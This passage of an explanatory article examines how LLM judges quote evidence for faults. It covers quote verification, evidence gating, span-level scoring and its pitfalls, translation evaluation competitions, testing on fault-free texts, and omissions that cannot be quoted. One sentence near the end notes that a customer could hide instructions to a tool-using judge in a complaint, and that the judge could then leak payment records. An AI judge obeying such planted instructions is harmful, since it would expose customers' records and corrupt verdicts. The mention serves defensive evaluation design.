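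### A real quote can come with a false accusation

A string match can show that the quoted words appear in the text, but not that they break the rule. If the judge quotes "We are sorry" and claims that it breaks R3, the match succeeds even though the apology blames nobody. A person or another model has to compare the quote with the rule to check the claim.

The two checks gave very different results in the clinical study. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. In one example, Opus advised a patient to take low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quote recommended the aspirin without mentioning the week. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether the quotes supported the claims and agreed with each of two human annotators on about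 90% of a sample of 70.

Much of the missing support was in the guideline sections that Opus had read. When DeepSeek searched them, it found enough further quotes to raise the share of supported claims to 85.1%. Opus's own share rose from 37.1% to 54.0% when Zhang, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to request a quote that supported every point of the claim, instead of a short quote. A judge of the kettle reply would also need more than a short quote, because a reader can't tell that "within 24 hours" is wrong without seeing the policy. Quoting "5 to 10 working days" from the specification next to it would let the reader check the accusation.

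A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a good quote either. In *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*, Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained some of the first judges that give a rating, an explanation and verbatim quotes together. The quotes support the explanation and come from the material the judge receives, such as a customer's conversation with a support agent. The researchers generated much of the training data with another model and discarded any example whose quote did not appear in that material.

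People then checked the judges' work on 50 summaries of support conversations. The largest REC model was right 97% of the time about whether a summary was faithful to the conversation, but its quotes had an F1 of only 0.63 against the passages that people had chosen. Mistral-7B, an ordinary small model, was also right 97% of the time, so the ratings alone would not have shown that its quotes were much worse, with an F1 of 0.08.

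### Evidence gating

Some systems use evidence gating, which counts a "fail" only if a program can find the evidence that the judge gives for it.

*FLOW-A11Y* (Fliti, Kokorina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people with disabilities can use a website. It carries out a task in a real browser, such as searching for a park and moving through the results with the keyboard, and records what happens. A Gemini model then judges the site against accessibility criteria and has to name the recorded evidence for every failure or warning. A program checks that evidence and changes the verdict to "incomplete" if it doesn't exist. If the evidence is only indirect, such as a missing label in the page's code with no sign of trouble in use, the program turns a "fail" into a "warning".

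An earlier version with weaker evidence handling produced 35 references to evidence that did not exist, and the final version produced none. The share of reported failures that were real rose from 23.5% to 41.4%, but the share of real failures that the system reported fell from 72.7% to 38.7%. Fliti and colleagues caution that the two runs covered different sets of cases and that several parts of the system had changed, so the gate may not explain the whole difference. Checking that the evidence exists also does not ensure that a reported failure is real. The program could find the evidence for all 29 failures that the final version reported, but 17 of them were wrong.

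*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a similar rule for judges that check claims against retrieved passages. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" stands only if the judge has rated at least one passage as supporting or refuting the claim, respectively, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". Because the judge rates the passages itself, the rule catches verdicts that contradict its ratings but not ratings based on a misread passage.

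If the shop adopted a gate, an accusation under R2 with an invented quote should be marked "unproven" rather than "pass", so that an employee can still look at the reply. Entries with an empty quote would need an exemption, or the gate would reject the entry about the missing deadline.

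## How often are the quoted faults real?

To find out how often quoted words break a requirement, researchers compare a judge's quotes with the spans that people marked in the same text. Precision is the share of the judge's quotes that people also marked, and recall is the share of people's marks that the judge found. A judge can find the right fault but quote too many or too few words, so researchers must also decide how much credit to give an inexact quote.

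### Scoring an inexact quote

Suppose an expert marks "within 24 hours" in the kettle reply, which is 15 characters long, and the judge quotes "refund you in full within 24 hours", which is 34. The quote contains the expert's whole span, so recall is 15 ÷ 15 = 1. Only 15 of the 34 quoted characters belong to the expert's span, so precision is 15 ÷ 34 = 0.44. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = (2 × 0.44 × 1) ÷ (0.44 + 1) = 0.61

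This quote would score 0 if it had to match the expert's span exactly and 1 if any overlap were enough. A reviser would probably make the same correction after reading either the expert's span or the judge's.

*Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) extends partial credit to whole lists of quotes. Its measure pairs each quote with at most one expert span, choosing the pairs that give the highest F1. It averages precision over all the judge's quotes and recall over all the expert's spans, with a 0 for each unpaired quote or span. Suppose the judge also quotes "We are sorry" as a breach of R3 and overlooks the sentence that does blame the customer. Precision is (0.44 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.22, recall is (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and F1 is 0.31. The missing deadline isn't counted because it has no span.

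A different method pools the characters of all the spans. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) scored the 2025 competition this way in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. Perrella and colleagues object that pooling makes long errors count for more than short ones, although severity in MQM and ESA does not depend on length. The rules of the 2026 competition, WMT26, use their measure, except that a major error has a weight of 1 and a minor error a weight of 0.25.

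The kettle reply shows how much this matters. If a judge quotes only one of the two quotable faults, and quotes it exactly, its recall is:

| Fault found | Characters pooled | Every fault counts the same | Weighted by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blame (46 characters, minor) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| The false promise (15 characters, major) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

### Some measures reward worse judges

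Perrella and colleagues tested the measures by making judges worse and checking whether their results fell. They first widened every quote by adding characters on both sides. Results improved under the rule that accepts any overlap, since a longer quote is more likely to touch a real error. Exact matching was too strict. F1 dropped almost to zero after a few extra characters, even though people often disagree about where an error begins and ends.

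They then deleted some of the judges' quotes at random. The effect on F1 depended on how they averaged over texts. Micro-averaging treats the whole test set as one long text, while macro-averaging computes F1 for each text and takes the mean. By convention, an empty list gets an F1 of 1 if the text has no marked errors, which was true of between 19% and 77% of translations in the test sets they examined. If 70 out of 100 texts have no marked errors, a judge that always returns an empty list gets a macro-averaged F1 of 0.70 and a micro-averaged F1 of 0.

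With macro-averaging, the judges' results rose as their quotes were removed. They rose further when Perrella and colleagues deleted the quote from every text in which a judge had found only one error. With micro-averaging, results fell, as they should.

The choice between macro- and micro-averaging can move a system from first place to last. Perrella and colleagues compared 13 systems on data from WMT25. AutoLQA41, a fine-tuned GPT model, came first under every macro-averaged measure but last under micro-averaged partial credit, with a recall of 5.8%. Qwen3 235B came tenth under macro-averaged partial credit and first under the micro-averaged version. They recommend micro-averaged partial credit, which passed both tests.

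Whether a judge seems mainly to raise false alarms or to miss errors can depend on how its quoted spans are counted. On the two language pairs with MQM annotations at WMT25, Yeom and colleagues' main entry averaged 7% precision and 34% recall when Lavie and colleagues pooled characters. When Perrella and colleagues gave each span equal weight, its precision was 35% and its recall 10%. A few very long spans could produce such a reversal.

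Small improvements need particular caution. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a system that finds errors in dialectal Arabic translations. Widening the spans of text it marks as errors raised its score by 0.0090 on the competition's measure but by only 0.0019 on the measure that Perrella and colleagues recommend. Popov and colleagues, who report expert-level error detection, count any overlap of at least one character as a match, though they also checked their results with other measures.

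### How often do people mark the same words?

Perrella and colleagues also used test sets in which three different people had annotated each translation. They treated one set of annotations as correct and scored the other two against it, along with four models. These are the results for people and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in percent:

| Test set | Precision, people | Precision, Sonnet | Recall, people | Recall, Sonnet |
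|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 39–43 | 33 | 44–45 | 30 |
| English to Chinese, 2022 | 30–36 | 34 | 25–26 | 22 |
| English to German, 2023 | 38–39 | 39 | 36–37 | 28 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 40–45 | 49 | 39–40 | 34 |

In three of the four test sets, Sonnet's quotes matched the reference annotations about as well as another person's marks did, or better. People still had the higher F1 in most comparisons, by ten points or more in some of the German ones, and a model scored higher than a person only twice. Sonnet fell behind mainly because it missed more errors.

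Earlier research on the same annotations found that automatic scores match or surpass human ones. Perrella and colleagues suggest that scores hide some of the judges' mistakes. If a judge of the kettle reply overlooks the blame and wrongly marks "Please return the kettle" as a minor fault, the penalty total is still 11. The score looks exactly right, but a reviser working from the list of faults would leave in an accusation and rewrite a harmless sentence.

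*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, an October 2026 study by Almaghout, Federmann and Gao of Apple, finds a wider gap between people and models. It covers Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. The F1 results were:

| Annotations and measure | Between people | Between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| WMT23, any overlap | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
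| WMT23, shared characters | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 |
| WMT25, any overlap | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| WMT25, shared characters | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |

On the WMT25 data, the models' results fall by almost half when the measure counts characters, while agreement between people hardly changes. The models often marked text in the right area, but different stretches of it than people did.

The models also had much more trouble with minor errors than with major ones. On WMT23, F1 for major errors was 0.45 between people and 0.31 to 0.43 for the models. For minor errors, it was 0.33 between people and at most 0.17 for the models. Three of the four models came close to human agreement on mistranslations, and one equalled it, but none got above 0.06 on punctuation, where people reached 0.28. As Almaghout and colleagues point out, minor errors matter more as translation systems improve, because they increasingly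 distinguish one good system from another.

### The WMT25 competition

WMT25 included a subtask on marking error spans in 16 language pairs. All the entrants used LLMs. GemSpanEval, the model that Juraska and colleagues trained to quote errors, had the highest average F1, at 13.5%. For 14 of the pairs, Lavie and colleagues had a second set of human annotations, which they scored the same way. They report an average F1 of 47.5% for these annotations, although the 14 figures they list average 40.0%.

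That average covers a huge range. These are six of the language pairs, with F1 in percent:

| Language pair | Best automatic system | Second human annotation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Maasai | 35.4 | 93.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| Czech to German | 15.1 | 35.0 |
| English to Czech | 10.6 | 18.2 |
| English to Chinese | 8.9 | 12.3 |
| English to Japanese | 10.1 | 12.0 |

In Maasai, many translations were so bad that annotators marked the whole segment, which makes it easy to agree on the boundaries. Annotators agreed far less where the errors were small and scattered. In Chinese and Japanese, they matched each other only slightly better than the best system matched them.

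The judges would almost certainly have caught the fault in the Arabic translations if they had followed their instructions. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that 60% of these translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. The annotators scored those 0, as the guidelines required. The four models in the study had the same instruction but scored them highly because the meaning was accurate.

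The human figures for WMT25 may also be too high. Perrella and colleagues warn that the same person may have made both annotations of a translation, and would tend to agree with their own earlier marks. They therefore left these annotations out of their comparison between people and models.

WMT26 took place on 28 and 29 October 2026. Its findings paper on automatic evaluation is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the programme on Machine Translate, a website about translation technology. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to run a judge on their own computers, but the tasks included both predicting scores and marking spans, and a model can be competitive at one without being good at the other. The results won't be directly comparable with those of WMT25 because the organisers changed the measure, the languages and the method of human annotation.

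### What counts as a correct span?

Annotators can have low agreement even when every error they mark is real. Suppose two people mark only real errors, but each finds just 40% of them, independently of the other. On average, only 40% of the first person's marks will match one of the second person's. A judge that also found 40% of the errors and marked nothing else would have a measured precision of about 40% when checked against one person's marks, even though every error it marked was real.

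There is some evidence that people overlook many errors. Perrella and colleagues calculated that the systems entered at WMT25 had an average precision of 21.6% against MQM annotations but 10.2% against ESA annotations. The difference may be partly due to the languages, but ESA annotators also tend to mark fewer errors, which leaves a judge with fewer spans to match. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had people revise automatic annotations and found that this revealed missed errors. Almaghout and colleagues cite another experiment in which annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment with a model's suggestions and 0.5 without them. Some of those extra marks may be bad suggestions that the annotators accepted too readily.

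Models and people both mark things that aren't errors. Kasner and colleagues checked 216 model annotations of data reports and propaganda, without knowing which model had made each one. They judged 49.5% correct and another 9.2% partly correct. They then checked 108 annotations that crowdworkers had made of the data reports in the same way, and judged 45.3% correct.

These percentages don't show how often a typical quote is right, because Kasner and colleagues sampled evenly across categories, which gives rare categories more weight than they have in practice. The two percentages also aren't quite comparable, since only the models' sample included propaganda, which all of the models found difficult. But even though the crowdworkers had passed a qualifying test, fewer than half of their sampled annotations were fully correct. Even the model annotations that Kasner and colleagues accepted had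 only a 51% character overlap with human annotations regardless of category, and 24% when the category also had to match.

Some of the models' false alarms were pedantic, such as marking rounded numbers as misleading. Others came from misreading the data. For example, a model wrote that there were no wind speed measurements when the data included them. In one case, a model marked a description of a game's length as an error but wrote in its explanation that the description "aligns with the data".

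How the models compared with people depended on the task. On the data reports, the best models mostly matched the agreement between two human annotators. On propaganda, where expert annotators chose among 18 techniques, the best model's agreement with the experts was 0.16, compared with 0.31 between the experts (1 is perfect agreement).

Detailed guidelines helped. When Kasner and colleagues removed them from the prompt, Llama 3.3's F1 on the data reports fell from 0.20 to 0.11 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.25 to 0.20. Asking for a reason with each quote made little difference to F1. When told to reason step by step first, Llama marked only a third as many errors, because its reasoning often led it to leave real errors unmarked.

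The difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy:

| Annotator | Cost per 1,000 reports | Time per report |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | $500 | 129 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $10.50 | 9 seconds |
| o3-mini | $3.60 | 22 seconds |

The reports averaged 118 words. At these prices, a developer could run o3-mini more than 100 times for the cost of one human annotation. But running one judge many times, or using many judges, removes only some of the false alarms. The Thakaa system's developers tested whether agreement between models could separate real quotes from false ones. When they compared a real quote with a false one, the real one had more support from other models 70% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They considered this too weak to use as a filter on its own. Voting also can't recover a fault that no model has quoted.

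It would be more useful for the shop to have an employee check each quote that doesn't match the expert's list before counting it as a false alarm, since some will probably be faults the expert overlooked. The shop could also have two experts annotate some of the same replies. If they agree on only half the spans, a judge that agrees with one of them on half may be doing as well as can be expected, or the requirements may be too vague to apply consistently.

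### The right sentence with the wrong verdict

A judge can also quote the right place without being able to tell whether anything is wrong there. If refund promises are often false, a judge could quote the promise in every reply. It would find all the false promises, but a test set of only faulty replies would not show that it also flags correct promises.

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, test for this with pairs of medical notes that describe the same case and differ by one sentence, which is correct in one note and wrong in the other. In the paper's example, the faulty note gives *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection, and the correct note gives *Haemophilus influenzae*. The model receives each note separately and must cite its evidence, analyse it, state its confidence and judge whether the note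 contains an error.

Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters on 680 pairs from four test sets, two in English, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. They tried two prompts, one neutral and one that told the model to prefer "no error" if the evidence was ambiguous, and two ways of sampling the answer. A model succeeded on a pair only if it flagged the faulty note and passed the correct one. Two coin flips would achieve this 25% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did worse. These are the results for the three best models and two of the others, averaged over all the tests:

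| Model | Faulty notes flagged | Correct notes passed | Both notes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2% | 56.0% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2% | 21.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% |

A score below 25% can come from a strong preference for one answer as well as from an inability to tell the notes apart. A model that ignored the notes and answered "error" at random 90% of the time would get both notes right in only 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs. Gemma 3-4B seems to have had both problems, since it flagged 94.2% of the faulty notes and 92.8% of the correct ones.

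F1 barely reflects this. If half the notes are faulty, a model that flags every note has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. On the larger English test set, the three models with the highest F1 got the fewest pairs right (4.5% to 5.9%).

The models' evidence was much better than their verdicts. Zhang and Beheshti examined the pairs in which a model had flagged both notes, the most common kind of failure. On the larger English test set, the evidence for the faulty note matched the erroneous sentence 69% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. On the other test sets, the figure was 87% for English, 70% for Chinese and 42% for Japanese.

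In 38% of these failures on the larger English set, the model found the one place where the notes differed but objected to both versions, citing the wrong sentence in the faulty note and the corresponding correct sentence in the other. It missed that place in both notes in only 18% of the failures.

It's less clear whether the models noticed anything wrong with these sentences. The altered sentence often gives the diagnosis, treatment or cause of the disease, so a model might cite it as evidence whether or not it contains an error. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that the prominence of such terms may explain part of the match. If so, the models were better at finding the most important sentence than at detecting the error.

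Asking the models to be more cautious didn't solve the problem. The cautious prompt raised or lowered the share of pairs a model got right by up to 12.8 points, but at least 13 models stayed below 25% with each prompt. With the cautious prompt, seven models switched from flagging most notes to passing most of them on at least one test set. Medical training helped more. MedGemma 27B got more than twice as many pairs right as the general-purpose Gemma 3-27B.

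A stronger model also helped. GPT-5 mini, which Zhang and Beheshti ran only on the larger English set, got 42.3% of pairs right, compared with 24.3% for the best open model there. But its F1 of 0.66 was about the same as that of the worst open models. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these and may do much better.

Zhang and Beheshti suggest using one step to find the relevant passage and another to decide whether it is wrong, but they didn't test this. For the kettle reply, the first step could quote every promise and the second could compare each one with the policy. A judge that quotes too readily would do less harm in the first step, provided that the second can reject its quotes.

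### The right words with the wrong reason

A judge can quote the right words and still mislead the reviser if its explanation is wrong. Suppose it quotes "within 24 hours", cites R2 and explains that customers have 30 days, not 24 hours. This explanation confuses the deadline for returning the kettle with the time a refund takes. The span and the requirement both match the expert's list, so every measure described above would give the judge full credit. But a reviser that followed the explanation would promise a refund within 30 days, which is still wrong.

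For this reason, it makes sense to count a fault as caught only if the judge's reason is also right. When Kasner and colleagues checked the models' annotations, they assessed the reasons separately and judged 50.5% of them correct and 12.5% partly correct, close to the figures for the annotations. Some of the other explanations covered only part of the problem, and some cited facts irrelevant to the marked words.

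The category can also be wrong. The models in that study sometimes found a real problem but mislabeled it, for example by calling a statement that contradicted the data "incoherent". People did this too, in 17 of the 108 human annotations. If the shop counts how often its replies break each requirement, these mistakes will distort the counts even when all the quotes are good.

Checking reasons takes more work than comparing spans, because a program can't do it by counting characters. An expert could write the correct reason for each fault in the test set, and a person or a second model could then compare the judge's reason with the expert's. For the quoted fault "within 24 hours", a correct reason would have to mention that refunds take 5 to 10 working days.

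### Testing a judge on clean texts

A judge asked to find faults needs to be tested on some texts that have none, but many test sets leave these out. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026), for example, uses 867 translations, each with at least one marked error. Such a test can show that a judge quotes harmless words alongside the real errors, but not how often it would return an empty list for a good translation.

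Almaghout and colleagues did measure how well error-free segments were identified. On the WMT25 data, F1 was 0.47 between people, between 0.25 and 0.37 for three of the models, and 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3.1, which presumably marked an error in almost every segment. DeepSeek's F1 for marking spans was about the same as the other models', so the problem would not have been visible from that score alone.

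A judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right, also depends on the proportion of clean texts. In the clinical study, Qwen 3-32B, the best of the open models, flagged 69.4% of faulty notes and 48.6% of correct ones. If half of the notes in a test set are faulty, 59% of its flags are right. If only 100 notes out of 1,000 are faulty, it flags 69 of those and 437 of the correct ones, so only 14% of its flags are right. A precision figure is therefore of little use unless the test set has about the same proportion of clean texts as the judge will see in use.

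Ordinary F1 is not much help for judging performance on clean texts. With micro-averaging, false alarms on clean texts lower precision, but the judge gets no credit for leaving a clean text alone. With macro-averaging, it gets so much credit that reporting no faults can be the best strategy. Kasner and colleagues use a separate measure for texts in which at least one annotator marked nothing. It is 1 if the other also marked nothing, 1/2 if the other marked one span, 1/3 for two spans, and so on. A simpler option is to report the share of clean texts for which the judge returned an empty list.

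WMT26 added a task in which systems only have to identify error-free segments. A segment counts as error-free if people marked no errors in it and scored it at least 85 out of 100. WMT26 evaluates systems with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives no credit for labeling every segment the same way. It automatically includes systems entered in the span-marking task and treats an empty list of error spans as an "error-free" label.

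Texts without faults can be hard to identify. On the long segments of WMT23, human annotators' agreement about which segments were error-free had an F1 of only 0.10, because a long translation nearly always contains something that one of the annotators dislikes. Requirements as specific as the shop's should cause fewer disputes, but a text that one person has passed may still contain a fault.

Comparing pairs of replies that differ in one phrase avoids some of this difficulty. The shop could take the kettle reply and change only "within 24 hours" to "within 10 working days". The new reply still blames the customer and omits the deadline, so a good judge should return the same list as before without the entry for R2. If it now quotes "within 10 working days", it was probably objecting to any promise rather than to what the promise said.

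If a judge raises no false alarms on 30 replies that contain no faults, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such replies with no false alarms.

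## Which faults cannot be quoted?

Besides the missing deadline in the kettle reply, several other kinds of fault are hard to quote. All of these examples could come from the shop's replies:

| Kind of fault | Example | How a judge can report it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The reply never gives the 30-day deadline | Quote the requirement or source passage that the reply fails to cover |
| Property of the whole text | The reply is cold, though no single sentence is rude | Mark the whole text |
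| Accumulation | The reply apologises in seven sentences, each of them fine on its own | Give a pass/fail label for a requirement that sets a limit |
| Contradiction | The first paragraph promises a refund within 10 working days, the last promises it tomorrow | Quote both passages as a pair |
| Outside evidence | "We sent your refund this morning" is false, but only the payment records show it | Give the judge tools to look it up |

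### Quoting what the text should have covered

According to *ACES* (2022), a collection of tests for translation metrics, MQM defines an omission as content that is in the source but missing from the translation, so a judge can quote the missing content from the source. For *Towards Fine-Grained Information* (2023), annotators marked omissions in the source sentence. Another professional relabelled a tenth of the data without seeing the first marks, and the two sets of labels agreed almost completely (0.97, where 1 is perfect).

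Annotators can do much the same when a text describes a short list of facts. In *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023), they marked wrong words in the text, then went through the input and counted the facts that the text didn't attempt to express. Without this second step, annotators can miss omissions. The four error categories in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) are incorrect, not checkable, misleading and other, so a text that left out half its data might have no marked errors.

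Some omissions can be tied to a specific passage. Kasner and colleagues use the category "misleading" for statements that are true but leave out something important. A judge could quote "Please return the kettle" as misleading because it omits the deadline, and the quote would show the reviser where to add it.

The shop's prompt allows an empty quote, which takes almost no extra work but can flag only missing content that someone thought to require. *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) points out that conversations contain a lot of useless information. A summary can rightly leave much of it out, so someone has to decide which parts matter.

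LLM judges are not good at deciding whether an answer is complete. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether answers to patients' questions were complete. The chance that a judge would score a complete answer above an incomplete one ranged from 49% to 66%, depending on the model, the prompt and the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

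Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant patient's abdomen, while the judge wanted warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. The label was right, but a reviser following the judge's reason would not have added the clinician's warning.

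### GreekBarBench's span judge

Experts can decide in advance what an answer must contain. *GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions from the Greek bar exam. In one case, a dermatologist's assistant uses a mislabelled bottle and burns a patient's face with pure acetic acid. According to the reference answer, the assistant is directly liable under article 914 of the Civil Code, and the dermatologist is liable as the employer under article 922. An answer that mentions only the dermatologist may contain no false words to quote, but the reference answer contains the words it left out.

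Chlapanis and colleagues compared two judges. The simple judge receives the facts, the legislation, the question, the reference answer and the answer to be graded. It writes an explanation and a score from 1 to 10 for each of three aspects: the use of the facts, the cited articles and the legal analysis.

The span judge also receives passages that legal experts highlighted in the reference answer, using a different colour for each aspect. The experts also marked the few words in these passages that are essential to a correct answer. The judge checks whether the answer covers the highlighted information and uses the result to choose its scores. To save effort, the experts didn't assign points to the passages.

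Two Greek lawyers scored models' answers to 87 questions in the same three ways. Chlapanis and colleagues then measured the judge's agreement with the lawyers using soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which compares how strongly the two sets of scores support ranking one system above another. For each pair of systems, a statistical test gives one p-value for the human scores and one for the judge's scores. SPA is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two p-values, averaged over all pairs. For example, a pair with p-values of 0.02 and 0.30 contributes 0.72 to the average.

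| Model used as judge | Simple judge | Span judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.751 | 0.794 |
| Krikri 8B | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.695 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.542 | 0.372 |

Both judges saw the whole reference answer, so the difference comes from the highlighting and the instructions for using it. The highlighting helped GPT-4.1-mini a great deal and hurt two of the seven models, but the average over all seven is 0.726 with either prompt. The best results are close to the two lawyers' agreement with each other (0.85), though the judges were compared with the lawyers' combined scores, which are easier to match.

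SPA also measures how well a judge compares systems, not whether it detects a particular missing argument. The span judge still returns scores. To quote faults, it would have to list the highlighted passages that the answer doesn't cover, and nobody has shown that it would list the right ones.

Running the judge cost under $60 for all the evaluations of 13 models. The larger burden is expert time, since every new question needs a reference answer with highlights. An answer that reaches the right conclusion by a different argument might also lose points. Some schemes require even more expert work. In GAMUT, which *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes, experts also rank the content by importance. A program then turns their work into yes/no questions, with a heavier penalty for contradictions than for omissions.

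### Checking one fact at a time

When there is no reference answer, a judge can make its own list of what the text should contain. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes of medical consultations. They paired each complete note with a version that had one fault. In 293 pairs the faulty note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it had something added or altered.

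Eight simple judges read the transcript and the note, then gave a verdict or a score. They rated the faulty note below the complete one in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission (ties count as half, so guessing gives 50%). In practice a judge sees only one note, and has to decide whether to flag it:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
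|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict on accuracy and completeness, eight calls | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score for accuracy and completeness, eight calls | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| One prompt that lists the facts and then checks them, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Separate steps that list the facts, grade their severity and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |

Listing the facts helped, although Fox and colleagues chose the flagging rules for the last two methods after seeing some of the results. The single prompt costs about $0.05 per note and returns only a score. The separate steps cost $0.45, but they return the missing fact, its severity and a quote from the transcript.

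In another test, giving a judge a list of facts helped less than checking each fact separately. A judge that gave one overall score ranked 57.0% of omission pairs correctly, and 63.4% when it also received the list. A method that labeled each fact "present" or "absent" reached 78.6%. This supports using a binary label for each requirement instead of asking a judge to track all the requirements while it looks for faults.

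The two fact-listing methods did much worse on real notes. On 261 notes from commercial products, they flagged 22.4% and 44.2% of the notes in which an earlier review had found no faults. Some of these flags may have been right, because the review could have missed omissions. Checking for missing facts is also a poor way to find invented ones, so the shop would still need a judge that quotes false statements.

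### Faults that no single sentence contains

A judge can report a cold tone by marking the whole reply. The reviser then learns what is wrong but not which words to change, which is little more than it would learn from a label with a reason.

Marking the whole reply also distorts measures that pool characters. Suppose the judge quotes the blame and the false promise exactly, 61 characters in all, and also marks the whole 158-character reply as cold. If the expert marked only the two quotable faults, precision falls from 1 to 61 ÷ 158 = 0.39.

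Evasiveness is sometimes easier to locate. If a customer asks who pays for postage and the reply describes the warranty, every sentence in the reply may be true, but the judge can still quote the customer's question and label it "unanswered".

MQM's scoring misses faults that accumulate, because seven apologies that are harmless individually score 0 points each and total 0. With a limit of two apologies, the judge could simply count them, but someone has to choose the limit, and two may be too few after a serious accident. The judge can quote all seven apologies as evidence, but it also has to explain that two may stay, or the reviser might delete them all and break R4.

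Annotators could also record such faults in the overall score that Kocmi and colleagues collect in Error Span Annotation. They could lower it for a tone that no single span captures, but the reviser wouldn't know why the score was lower. Published tests of judges that mark spans seem to provide little evidence about tone or accumulation, so it is unclear how well any of these repairs work.

An entry for a contradiction needs two quotes, but Kasner and colleagues' format gives each annotation only one start and one end. Their format has a category for facts that the text has already mentioned, but an annotator can identify the first mention only in the written reason. If the judge quotes both promises about the refund, it should also explain that the policy supports the first, so that the reviser changes the second. Checking every pair of sentences separately would take 6 comparisons for a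 four-sentence reply and 4,950 for a 100-sentence text.

Fox and colleagues' two best methods missed most cases of a similar fault. In 57 pairs, the researchers removed a fact from one part of the note but left a full restatement elsewhere. For example, the doctor's conclusions might rely on a finding that the examination section no longer records. The separate steps flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four. A careful reader could still find the fact, so some of these notes may be good enough. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

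### When the evidence is outside the text

A judge can quote "We sent your refund this morning", but it can't tell from the reply whether the sentence is true. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing evidence. One is the state of the world outside the text, such as files, database records or the result of running a program. The other is knowledge the judge lacks, such as the current guidelines for a drug.

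An "agentic" judge can look for such evidence. It chooses a check, adds the result to its evidence, and either runs another check or gives its verdict. For the refund, it could look up the order, find no payment, and return the quoted sentence with the payment record. The survey examined the designs of 34 judges with tools in detail, and most of them relied on running code or searching for information.

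The survey also compares five agentic judges with three that reason without tools. The benchmarks ask which of two responses is better, and the figures are percentages:

| Judges | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge, which can run code | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Four other agentic judges | 52.0–87.6 | 50.2–66.9 | 44.8–51.9 |
| Three reasoning judges without tools | 80.1–86.0 | 70.4–73.9 | 64.6–67.7 |

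TIR-Judge was the only agentic judge that did consistently well, and it still scored slightly below the best judge without tools on JudgeBench. But these benchmarks give every judge the same fixed pairs of responses and only partly test whether it can find missing evidence. The shop can learn very little from them about how often a judge with access to payment records would catch a false claim about a refund.

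Each extra check takes time and money, and a judge can look up the wrong claim or misread what it finds. Tools also create security risks. A customer could hide instructions to the judge in a complaint, and a judge that stores payment records might leak them. The shop could limit the damage by letting the judge read only the records for the relevant order.

A cheaper option is to mark a claim as uncheckable and pass it to an employee. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) has a similar category for passages that a reader can't understand without outside help, and it doesn't treat these passages as errors in themselves.

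### Does having to quote make judges overlook these faults?

A judge that must quote text for every fault might fail to report a missing deadline, or might attach the fault to an arbitrary sentence. No published experiment seems to have tested this by giving the same judge the same texts with and without requiring quotes.

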